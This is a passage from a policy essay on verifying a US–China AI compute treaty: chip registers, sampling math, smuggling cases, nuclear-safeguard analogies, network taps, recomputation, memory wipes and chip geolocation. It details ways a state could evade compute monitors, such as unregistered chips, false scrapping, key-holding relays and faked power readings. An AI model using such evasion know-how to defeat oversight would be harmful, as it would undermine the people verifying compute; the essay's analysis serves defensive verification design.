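China controls the same trade as an importer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had let some into the mainland but had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese customs officers record imported servers, and public institutions leave records of what they buy. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to likely users in China.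 University purchases were one of the routes. A Chinese ministry could build much of a register from such material, though a purchase record does not prove that the chip is still at the buyer's address.

The European Union has gone furthest in making data centres report, but it does so for energy policy, not to count AI chips. Operators with more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year on energy, equipment and data traffic, according to the industry association EUDCA. Five hundred kilowatts is enough to power about 400 H100s. The European Commission (2026) plans to use the data to give data centres energy labels.

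Only about 770 facilities, or 36 per cent of those that should have reported, did so in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Operators could leave out data that they had no system to collect in 2023, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry. Confidentiality between landlords and tenants also made reporting harder, since the company that runs a building often does not own the machines in it. The Uptime Institute wants whoever operates the equipment to report on it directly.

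Nearly two thirds of these operators were missing, even though they had little reason to hide anything. A new chip register would probably also have many innocent gaps at first. Rivals would have trouble distinguishing cheating from slow administration, which would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to start early.

### Three hundred chips out of 100,000

Once a register exists, inspectors do not need to look at every chip. Suppose that a government declares 100,000 chips and has secretly removed 1,000 of them. An inspector draws serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. Each draw has a 99 per cent chance of picking a chip that is still in place, so for *n* draws:

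chance of finding a gap = 1 − 0.99^n

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on a register are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gone. That chance depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the length of the list, so 300 checks would work just as well for a million chips with 10,000 missing. If the government had removed only 100 of the 100,000, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

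Whether a loss of 1,000 chips is serious depends on the treaty's limit. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s need about a month for a training run of 10^24 operations, the lowest of the proposed limits. A run of 10^26 would take them eight years. Under a high limit, a cheat has to take many more chips, so a small sample will probably reveal the loss. Belfield also argues that a frontier training run needs so many chips that random audits would probably be enough.

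The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips and that the site has no time to prepare. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the American bill because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheaper test, in which the regulator names a few serial numbers and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. This is a good way to tell whether a chip is still in Malaysia or has gone to China. It would work less well for a treaty on training, because the owner could retrieve the chip from a secret cluster in the next province in time.

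The inspector also has to know that the chip is real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the charges, the conspirators prepared for an inspection by replacing servers that had already left for China with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Checking serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas, but switching the machines on and verifying the chips' identities cryptographically probably would have.

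Even a manufacturer can struggle to track its chips after selling them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, outsiders still could not tell whether the other 50,000 chips had left the region or were in a warehouse.

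Chips missing from a sample can also have an innocent explanation, such as outdated records. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips are gone, a random sample of 300 will include three missing chips on average. If half a per cent of the register's entries are out of date, the same sample would typically turn up one or two apparent absences. A missing chip therefore gives inspectors reason to ask questions, but they need an accurate register to draw conclusions from the answers.

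A more basic limit is that the inspector draws every serial number from the register, so the sample can't include a chip the government never registered. This holds even if the inspector checks all 100,000 entries.

### A balance for the whole country

To look for unregistered chips, inspectors have to estimate how many the country should have. The sum resembles the one for material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant:

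unexplained chips = production + imports − exports − scrapped − registered

Suppose a country has produced 400,000 AI chips, imported 750,000, exported 100,000 and scrapped 50,000. It should have a million. If its register lists 980,000, 20,000 are unexplained.

If a register's total of one million chips is uncertain by 2 per cent, inspectors cannot tell a secret cluster of 20,000 chips from sloppy records. If those chips were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than five months.

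Plutonium accounts always contain some measurement error, but chips come in whole numbers, so two careful people who count the same rack will agree. The errors in a chip balance come from paperwork, such as late reports and deliveries that one country books in December and the other in January. Better records can reduce these errors, so in principle the 2 per cent could fall to almost nothing. This is the main technical advantage of chip accounting over nuclear accounting.

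The errors in present trade records, however, are much larger than 2 per cent. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years. CSET says nobody knows the exact volume, but an error of that size would hide a gap of 20,000 chips.

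The comparison was only possible because both countries kept records, and in this case China's were more complete. Chinese importers had less reason to lie, since the sale broke American rules, but a Malaysian exporter did have a reason. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a consignment being shipped between two Asian countries, which its owners had declared to customs as electric components.

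Definitions can change the balance just as much. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are on Chinese territory but outside the mainland's customs border. If American negotiators counted them and Chinese negotiators did not, their totals would differ by thirty times the gap in the example without either side lying.

### Why a chip is not like plutonium

A missing chip is hard to find. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips have few distinctive physical features and look much like other computers from a distance. Chips also lack the radioactive traces that gave North Korea away. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than try to find them later.

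AI chips also become outdated, and Belfield argues that nobody can usefully stockpile them because each generation falls behind within months or years. Plutonium from the 1970s, by contrast, is still usable in a weapon. To keep up with the leading developers, a government with a secret cluster would have to smuggle in new chips repeatedly, risking detection each time.

This is reassuring only if the danger lies in being ahead of others. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. As a hidden cluster ages, it falls behind the best clusters, but the models it can train keep getting better. If the treaty is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, chips that went missing years ago can become more of a threat over time.

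The largest difference between chips and plutonium is that a chip can be misused without being moved. An inspector who finds a canister of plutonium in its store knows that it is not in a bomb, but a chip in its registered rack could be answering customers' questions or taking part in a forbidden training run, and its entry in the register would be the same. The secretariat in the reference agreement could use a complete register to calculate how much computing a country is capable of, and therefore the most it could train. It would need other evidence to find out what the country did train.

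### When the government is the cheat

Much of the work on chip registers is about catching companies and smugglers. Belfield's chain of custody relies on companies' fear of being held responsible for chips they lose. But a national regulator will not punish a company that handed over its chips on its own government's orders.

The simplest way for a government to hide chips is to leave them off the register. An official tells a factory or a customs office not to record a batch. Those chips then have no entry to falsify later, no sample drawn from the register will include them, and they can be detected only if someone can work out the country's total from other sources.

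A government could take working chips off the register by falsely reporting them as scrapped. Inspectors could roughly check reported breakdowns against the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent. At that rate, a government with a million chips would report about 4,500 breakdowns a year, so inspectors would question a report of 30,000. But data centres also retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run, and they do so in large batches at irregular times. A government could hide thousands of chips among these genuine retirements unless outsiders watched the destruction. The plan for governments to buy up broken chips would guard against repairs by private shops, but it would also supply a dishonest government with chips it could repair.

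Military exemptions can also let a government hide chips legally. Scher and Thiergart warn that a duty to declare every medium or large data centre would also cover those that run classified networks, and they advise countries to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites. If negotiators exempted military chips anyway, the balance would need another figure for chips transferred to the armed forces, which only the government could supply. An exemption for 3 per cent of a million chips would cover 30,000, and the declaration would still count as complete.

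The government can also pressure the companies whose records are supposed to provide an independent check on its register. A cloud provider's purchase records, a chipmaker's delivery notes and the ministry's register might agree because one official dictated all three. More people would then know about the fraud, and any of them might reveal it. But agreement between the documents proves little to an outsider who sees nothing else if one government has power over everyone who wrote them.

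A national register would miss some computing power even if every entry were true. Megaspeed rented out chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal under American rules. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely in this way probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A register of chips on Chinese soil would rightly leave out chips in Malaysia, and a Malaysian register, if there were one, might name only their Singaporean owner. The reference agreement would therefore have to require each government to declare its companies' large training runs abroad as well as at home.

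### What a signed list is still good for

Scher and Thiergart answer much of this. Their approach needs the inspected state to take part, but they do not assume that it tells the truth, and they want the system to make it hard to lie without getting caught. A signed list of serial numbers helps. If an inspector, a defector or a photograph later reveals that a listed chip is at another address, the government has to explain a specific contradiction. If a chip turns up that is not on the list, the government has broken its duty to declare it. Without a declaration, the government could say that it had never claimed to know where its chips were.

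In late 2026 a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the manufacturer, had shipped it to Malaysia. Gigabyte's records could show where it first shipped the server, but not who sent it on. If Malaysia had kept a register with an up-to-date entry for the server, investigators would have known its last holder. An honest government would want that information, because companies on its territory can put it in breach of an agreement it intended to keep.

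A good register also makes it harder to cheat by splitting a training run between distant sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that such a run is less efficient and needs more chips in total. If the register covers most of the world's chips, an evader has to get the extra ones through large-scale smuggling or secret manufacture. That is a real obstacle for a company but a weaker one for a state, given how many chips smugglers seem to have moved into China within two years while American officials were trying to stop them.

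The argument for a signed list is sound, but it depends on a second source of information. A false declaration does not harm the government that signed it until somebody finds a chip where it should not be or shows that the declared total is too low.

### How much the manufacturers know

The few companies that make and sell the chips are the most promising second source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors, and compare them with owners' declarations. If Nvidia's books showed 300,000 chips delivered to Chinese customers and China's register listed only 200,000 from Nvidia, the Chinese government would have to account for the other 100,000.

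Sales records limit how far a government can lie, but only loosely. Nvidia sells partly through server builders and distributors, and the distributors usually sell on to a large and scattered network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to follow every chip through this network, and they warn that companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure ownership. A government that registered fewer chips than its country had bought could claim that resellers had shipped the rest elsewhere. Chips smuggled into China appear in the seller's books as sales to Malaysia or Thailand, so China could leave them out without contradicting any record of sales to China. It might even feel obliged to leave them out, because an honest register would give Washington the serial numbers of every chip that had evaded American export controls.

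The check also favours the United States, because American officials can demand Nvidia's records and Chinese officials cannot. Alphabet and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, so many of these chips are never sold to an outside buyer. The best independent evidence of how many exist would be TSMC's production records in Taiwan. China would therefore have to trust American companies and a Taiwanese one to learn whether the American register was complete.

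Sales records are a weaker check on Chinese chips than on foreign ones, and Chinese chips are becoming more important. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts Chinese makers' share of the country's AI server market at 41 per cent in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 per cent, from roughly 95 per cent in 2022. These are shares of one year's market, and China's stock still includes older foreign chips, but each year of such sales reduces the portion of the stock that foreign manufacturers have records of. The superintelligence treaty lists Huawei among the companies whose sales records inspectors should obtain. Those records are in China, where the government could decide what they contain.

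Outsiders could try to estimate Chinese production from its inputs. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment, especially the most advanced lithography machines, could prevent covert chipmaking for years. That is plausible for a secret factory, but a known factory that understates its output is harder to catch. Its number of working chips depends on the yield, the share that pass their tests. If a plant processes 20,000 silicon wafers a year, each with room for 60 large chips, it makes 360,000 working chips at a yield of 30 per cent and 480,000 at 40 per cent. An outsider who knew every machine in the plant but not the yield could be wrong by 120,000 chips a year, six times the gap in the national balance. To narrow that range, foreign inspectors would have to see the factory's test results or count the chips as they leave the plant.

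## Could an international body watch data centres itself?

Foreign inspectors who count chips as they leave a Chinese factory do not need Beijing's production figures. Direct international monitoring would make checks on data centres independent of government figures too. For this, the joint secretariat in the reference agreement would need a permanent presence at large American and Chinese sites. Two earlier designs for nuclear control, a 1946 plan for international ownership and the sensor network that detects nuclear tests, relied less on governments' own accounts than the IAEA does.

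### The plan to own the dangerous plants

In early 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired the group. Its leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a State Department official, oversaw the work, and the group's proposal became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

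The consultants rejected the idea of letting nations run their own nuclear plants under international inspection, because they did not think inspectors could keep up with governments that were free to operate dangerous plants and had reasons to misuse them. They wanted an international authority instead to control the world's uranium and to own and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Nations would keep less dangerous facilities, such as small research reactors.

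International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Where national enrichment plants are legal, an inspector has to prove that a government is misusing one. Under the consultants' plan, a national enrichment plant would have been a breach in itself, so inspectors would only have had to find it. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, everybody would notice, and other countries would still have theirs.

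Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. It added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly developing its own bomb, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons to come first. It also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the Americans could usually count on a majority. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

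States later settled for the kind of inspection that the planners of the 1940s had rejected. Ozga (2001) argues in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that governments knew the IAEA system was weaker but preferred an imperfect system to none. Ozga also argues that the system then failed in the ways the early analysts had predicted, and Iraq's secret programme supports this. But nobody tried international ownership, the stronger plan, so there is no record of what it would have missed.

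The failure of 1946 is a strong argument against international ownership of AI data centres, which would mean taking over an industry whose largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars each. It is a weaker argument against monitoring, because companies would keep their data centres and foreign staff would only observe. But the dispute about what should come first could easily return, because the leading country will want proof that verification works before it limits itself, and its rival will not want to open its facilities while the leader keeps its advantage.

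### Sensors that listen through rock

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its members have built most of its monitoring network anyway. The planned network has 321 stations, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. The stations send their data to an international centre in Vienna, which shares it with member states. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 without relying on North Korea's own reports.

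So governments can agree to an international body that collects its own evidence, and can fund it for decades. But the method works because the effects of explosions cross borders. A one-kiloton nuclear explosion releases about as much energy as a one-gigawatt data centre uses in 70 minutes. The explosion releases it in a fraction of a second and shakes the ground on other continents, while the data centre gives it off gradually as warm air and water. Satellites can detect the heat of a large site, but they can't tell from it whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find out, the body has to put its instruments inside the building, which requires the host's consent.

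Even the test-ban network depends on the governments that host its stations. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site released radioactivity, and several Russian stations that measure radiation stopped sending data to Vienna for some days. Norwegian instruments had already recorded the blast, so other countries knew that something had happened. If a government cut off the instruments inside a data centre, no station in a neighbouring country could supply the missing data.

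### Inspectors at the gate

Suppose that China declares a site with 100,000 H100s and allows the secretariat's staff to stay there. They would start by matching the delivered chips with the declaration, putting cameras on the doors and racks, and sealing equipment that nobody should open. Such work is ordinary in other industries, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, lists several precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in use.

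A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors stay at the gates of designated former missile factories for up to thirteen years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside the plant. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could similarly stop anyone from removing chips for a hidden cluster. This would be better than periodically checking a sample of chips from a register, because the check may come months after the chips have gone. But the inspectors would learn little about how the operator used the chips that stayed.

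A power meter under the secretariat's control can show whether machines declared idle really are idle, because chips draw much more electricity when they are working hard. Heat measurements provide a second check, which makes either reading harder to fake. But both are poor at distinguishing one kind of heavy computing work from another.

The cables between the chips are a better clue. In training, thousands of chips adjust one model together and have to exchange very large amounts of data. When a finished model answers questions, which engineers call inference, small groups of chips can work separately and send out mainly text. Inspectors could therefore limit cable capacity at any site whose owner declares it to be for inference only. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, it could still send a great deal of text, but a full set of adjustments to a model with a trillion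 internal numbers, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to leave the rack.

Developers have found ways to train with much less communication. The developers of Covenant-72B, a mid-sized language model, compressed the training updates about 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model, and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its results. Training would take roughly ten times as long but would still be possible. The limit is also useless at sites where the operator has permission to train, and the reference agreement allows training of any size if the government declares it. At those sites, the secretariat has to check the work itself.

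### Rerunning a sample of the work

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. As Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers can fit taps to any existing AI data centre, where it connects to the outside world or between the machines inside it.

No company would let a rival government read this traffic, since it contains customers' messages and trade secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore proposes that the foreign verifier should receive only hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a block of data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data. A check on one customer's question would go like this:

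1. The question arrives by cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes everything that passes, without interpreting it.
2. The operator and the verifier both receive the hashes and store them. The operator also keeps the traffic, or a way of reproducing it exactly, and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, perhaps after months, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers on the site.
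4. Those computers hash the traffic again. If the result differs from the stored hash, the operator has failed the check.
5. They then rerun the job with the model and settings that the operator declared, and compare the answer with the recorded one.
6. Only a minimal verdict leaves the site.

This still begins with an account from the inspected side, because the operator writes the list that explains the traffic. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on the same basic design, in which the operator declares its work and outside devices check it. Unlike with a national register, the verifier already holds a fingerprint of everything that crossed the cable, so an operator who invents a harmless explanation for a training run needs one that reproduces the recorded traffic exactly.

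The verifier does not need to rerun much. Suppose that the checking computers have 1 per cent of the site's capacity and need ten times as much computing as the original chips for the same job. They can then recheck one job in 1,000. If the operator has given a false account of *n* jobs of similar size:

chance of escaping every check = 0.999^n

If each job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, the chance that 3,000 false jobs all escape a check is about 5 per cent. A training run split into 100,000 such jobs would have practically no chance of escaping. But the agreement must limit the size of a single job, because an operator who could declare a whole training run as one job would face only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a check.

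The harder problem is deciding whose computers should do the checking. The verifier will not trust a machine supplied by the operator, and the operator will worry that the verifier's machine is leaking secrets. Cankaya doubts that two rival states can build a chip they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore brings its own machine, both machines receive the same data, and no result leaves until their outputs match. Both sides then have to trust only simple parts that they can examine under a microscope, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light.

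*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this approach to every wire that leaves a cluster. It adds a gateway that removes signals someone might hide in the timing of messages or in the light that carries them. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

Even an honest site will sometimes fail a check. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and two computers can get slightly different results by adding the same numbers in a different order. If the secretariat treats every mismatch as a breach, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement, but operators could cheat if they were allowed to blame every mismatch on a fault. Measurement error gave the operators of plutonium plants a similar excuse. At a data centre, though, the verifier can test more of the stored record, and a hidden training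 run would leave many false entries in it. Cankaya wants the two sides to learn the typical faults in advance and to agree on how to investigate a mismatch until they find either an error or a deliberate breach.

### A rack and two servers

Engineers have only begun to build this. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, then described two projects. Amodo is fitting network taps to one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and will recompute a sample of the recorded work. It uses DiFR, which compares a model's recorded answers with those from a rerun and tolerates small numerical differences.

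Amodo's engineers have also measured how long it takes to wipe a machine's memory. Wiping matters because a tap only picks up what crosses the cable, so it could miss a model that an operator trains and keeps inside a group of chips. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes tests in which the machine has to fill its memory with a long series of numbers, each calculated from earlier ones. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random places and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If a secret model were still taking up some of that space, the machine would have to recalculate the missing numbers and would answer too late.

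samdorey estimates from speeds measured on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of a newer system, the GB200, would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disks. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. The whole system has to be wiped at once, or the operator could move data from one disk to the next. At these speeds nobody could wipe a working data centre every day unless its designers kept the disks outside the monitored group of chips. The measurements concern a supporting technique and do not show whether Amodo's recomputation would catch a cheat.

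The other project will test such a system by attacking it. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing plans to fit instruments to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. It relies partly on signed statements from the hardware, so the project does not test outside instruments alone. The institute's own red team, which plays the attacker, will try to fake power readings, forge the signed statements, hide network traffic and tamper with the machines. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and both sides have committed to publishing the results, including failures.

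Lucid's document sets out an 18-month plan and does not report results. One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a cheat able to exploit the full error could secretly use the equivalent of 10,000 chips. At the rate assumed throughout, these could do about 10^25 operations in a month, which is ten times the lowest limit in the published proposals and a hundredth of the highest. If the target were met, power readings would therefore help detect the largest secret runs, but smaller ones would require other evidence.

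Lucid calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved, and expects the hardest part to be the number of devices and proving that workers have installed them correctly. It cites a review by Amodo, which found that the underlying algorithms had advanced a good deal, but that the security of the checking computers, the correct installation of taps and physical security were all behind schedule, and that nobody had started attacking a recomputation system. A secretariat that opened today would have cameras, seals, power meters and resident inspectors that work, but no competent opponent would have tried to fool its recomputation equipment.

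### The draft treaty and the off switch

MIRI's draft treaty is written for a world in which governments fear superintelligent AI enough to stop its development. With some exceptions, it would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and anything larger would be forbidden. The 16-chip limit fits these thresholds because, by the treaty's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24.

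This revives part of the reasoning of 1946. Owners could keep their chips, but any large cluster outside a declared site would be a breach, just as a national enrichment plant would have been. Inspectors would not have to work out what the cluster was for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate continuous monitoring of declared sites, using inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If the body found that these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or instruments would keep confirming that they were off. In nuclear safeguards, a plant keeps running while inspectors report a question they cannot settle. Under this proposal the chips would stop, which would give the operator a strong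 reason to help inspectors find an answer.

The rule also suits existing instruments, since a power meter can show whether a chip is running even though it can't easily distinguish training from inference. But if verification technology is poor, the rule would shut down honest businesses. Recomputation is so untested that the body would have to depend heavily on resident inspectors and restricted cables, or else turn off a large part of the industry. Governments that believe in a serious risk of extinction might accept this. The reference agreement assumes only that each side wants warning of the other's progress, and an automatic shutdown seems far too drastic for that purpose.

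The United States and China would keep close control of the body, because at first they would be the only members of its Executive Council. The council acts only by consensus and must approve any special inspection that a party demands on suspicion. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, so either government could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips. The drafters expect both countries to keep checking each other independently. They chose this arrangement to reflect where power lies, which is much the same reason that the Soviet Union defended the veto Baruch tried to abolish.

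### What could work within five years

*Verification for International AI Governance*, which Harack and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025, is often more optimistic. It finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, but those that would work today are mainly agreements to pool resources or to share knowledge and chips. Sharing works only if the sender can accept the risk of misuse. The paper finds that rules on what data centres compute, which include the reference agreement, cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

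The estimate rests on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The second is that better algorithms may quickly get more ability out of the same compute. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to cover that work in detail. A system that succeeds under all four should also succeed in easier conditions, so the positive finding is stronger than one based only on present technology.

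In the system Harack and colleagues describe, engineers would install simple, specialised verification devices in each data centre. The parties would also build another data centre that they had all inspected, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. This system resembles the taps and checking computers in Cankaya's design. The inspectors could work directly for the two governments, as they did when Americans and Soviets checked each other's missiles. The instruments could work without an international agency, though one may help other countries trust the findings.

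Five years of serious effort from July 2025 would end in 2030. By late 2026 the visible hardware was a rack of H200s and two H100 servers, and Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of people and money. The Berkeley workshop found essentially nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. That is a practical as well as a political problem, because the designs require each side to build equipment it trusts, and China would have to start almost from nothing. The five years are best counted from when governments start paying for the work.

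### What the host still controls

With this kind of monitoring, the government no longer supplies the figures, but it still decides which sites the monitors see. In the draft treaty, each country has 120 days to send the technical body a register of its chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors can accompany the national authorities while they gather the chips, and other countries can compare the register with their own intelligence, but someone other than the government will have to find any site it leaves out.

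The host government also controls visas, roads, the power grid and the local police. The draft treaty tries to limit these powers, for example by suggesting that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A government could still delay them by saying that a visa office was short of staff or that a burst pipe had closed a hall. In 2023 Iran used its right to reject individual inspectors to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced people, and the inspections formally continued without them.

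Cutting off the instruments quietly is harder, because the tap produces a steady stream of hashes and, as Cankaya points out, a verifier would notice if it stopped. A real power failure would also stop the chips, so a site whose chips kept running after its monitors stopped reporting would look very suspicious. The parties would still need to agree beforehand how long a gap to tolerate. Otherwise, a government could cause a series of short failures and argue about each one.

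A government can always expel the inspectors. The usual reply is that expulsion is itself a warning. The consultants gave the same answer in 1946 to the danger that a state might seize the international plants on its soil. North Korea gave a clear warning of this kind in December 2002, when it removed the seals at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and ordered the IAEA's inspectors out. A month later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Other governments had nearly four years of warning but failed to stop it from testing its first bomb in October 2006.

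An AI breach could be much quicker, because the chips would already be installed and running. At the rate assumed earlier, a government that expelled inspectors and put a whole site to work on one training run would pass the proposed limits after these times:

| Training limit (operations) | Site with 100,000 H100s | Site with 700,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 4 days |
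| 10^27 | 9½ months | 6 weeks |

Under the lowest limit, the warning would come too late for any diplomatic response. Under the highest, the other government would have weeks or months to protest, impose sanctions or start its own training run. The superintelligence treaty relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Its drafters recognise the danger and note that destroying the chips and the factories could give the world a decade or more of warning, but they chose to keep the chips.

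A government can keep a false register for years while everything looks normal from abroad. To misuse a monitored data centre, it has to defeat instruments it did not build or do something that its rival will notice the same day. This is the main advantage of direct monitoring over national accounts, and it holds even though the host government controls access to the site. If the government expelled the monitors, outsiders could no longer tell what the chips were computing, but at a site that uses a gigawatt of power, satellites could probably still show whether it had turned them off.

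## Could the chips report on their own use, without relying on governments?

A government can expel inspectors and unplug their instruments, but removing a feature that the manufacturer built into every chip would be harder. The feature would also stay with a chip that was moved to another building. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives another reason to consider hardware. A forbidden computation leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find, so the paper calls for technology that monitors computations as they happen and, ideally, blocks those that break the rules.

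### A secret key in the silicon

Most of these mechanisms depend on attestation, in which a chip signs statements about itself. A check has four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. It also issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Later, a verifier sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip calculates a hash of its low-level software, adds the random number and signs both with the secret key.
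4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and compares the hash with those of approved software versions.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. A successful check shows that the answer came from a device that holds the chip's key and is running approved software. It does not show where the chip is or what it is computing.

### Ten milliseconds and 1,500 kilometres

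To find out where a chip is, a verifier can time its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point, but it would not show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Indonesia.

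The real distance is usually much shorter, because light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its full speed, cables take detours, and equipment along the way adds delays. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, since no signal travels faster than light, but a slow one proves little because the network might just be busy. If an owner moved the chip to Shenzhen and left a relay in Singapore, each question would travel about 2,600 km and back, adding at least 17 milliseconds. A relay with a copy of the chip's secret key could reply without that delay, which is why Scher and Thiergart see protecting the key as the main security problem.

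Several servers in different places can narrow the area. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to enforce an export rule that depends only on whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Under the reference agreement, though, both countries may own the chips, and the secretariat needs to know whether they are in the declared building. A government that moved 10,000 chips to a secret hall 15 km away could pass the test every time.

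Even this accuracy requires nearby servers. If a chip were in Inner Mongolia, a single server 1,300 km away in Seoul could at best show that the chip was somewhere inside a circle that also contains Beijing and Shanghai. To do much better, the secretariat would need servers inside China, connected to Chinese networks, and would have to protect them from the host.

### Counting operations

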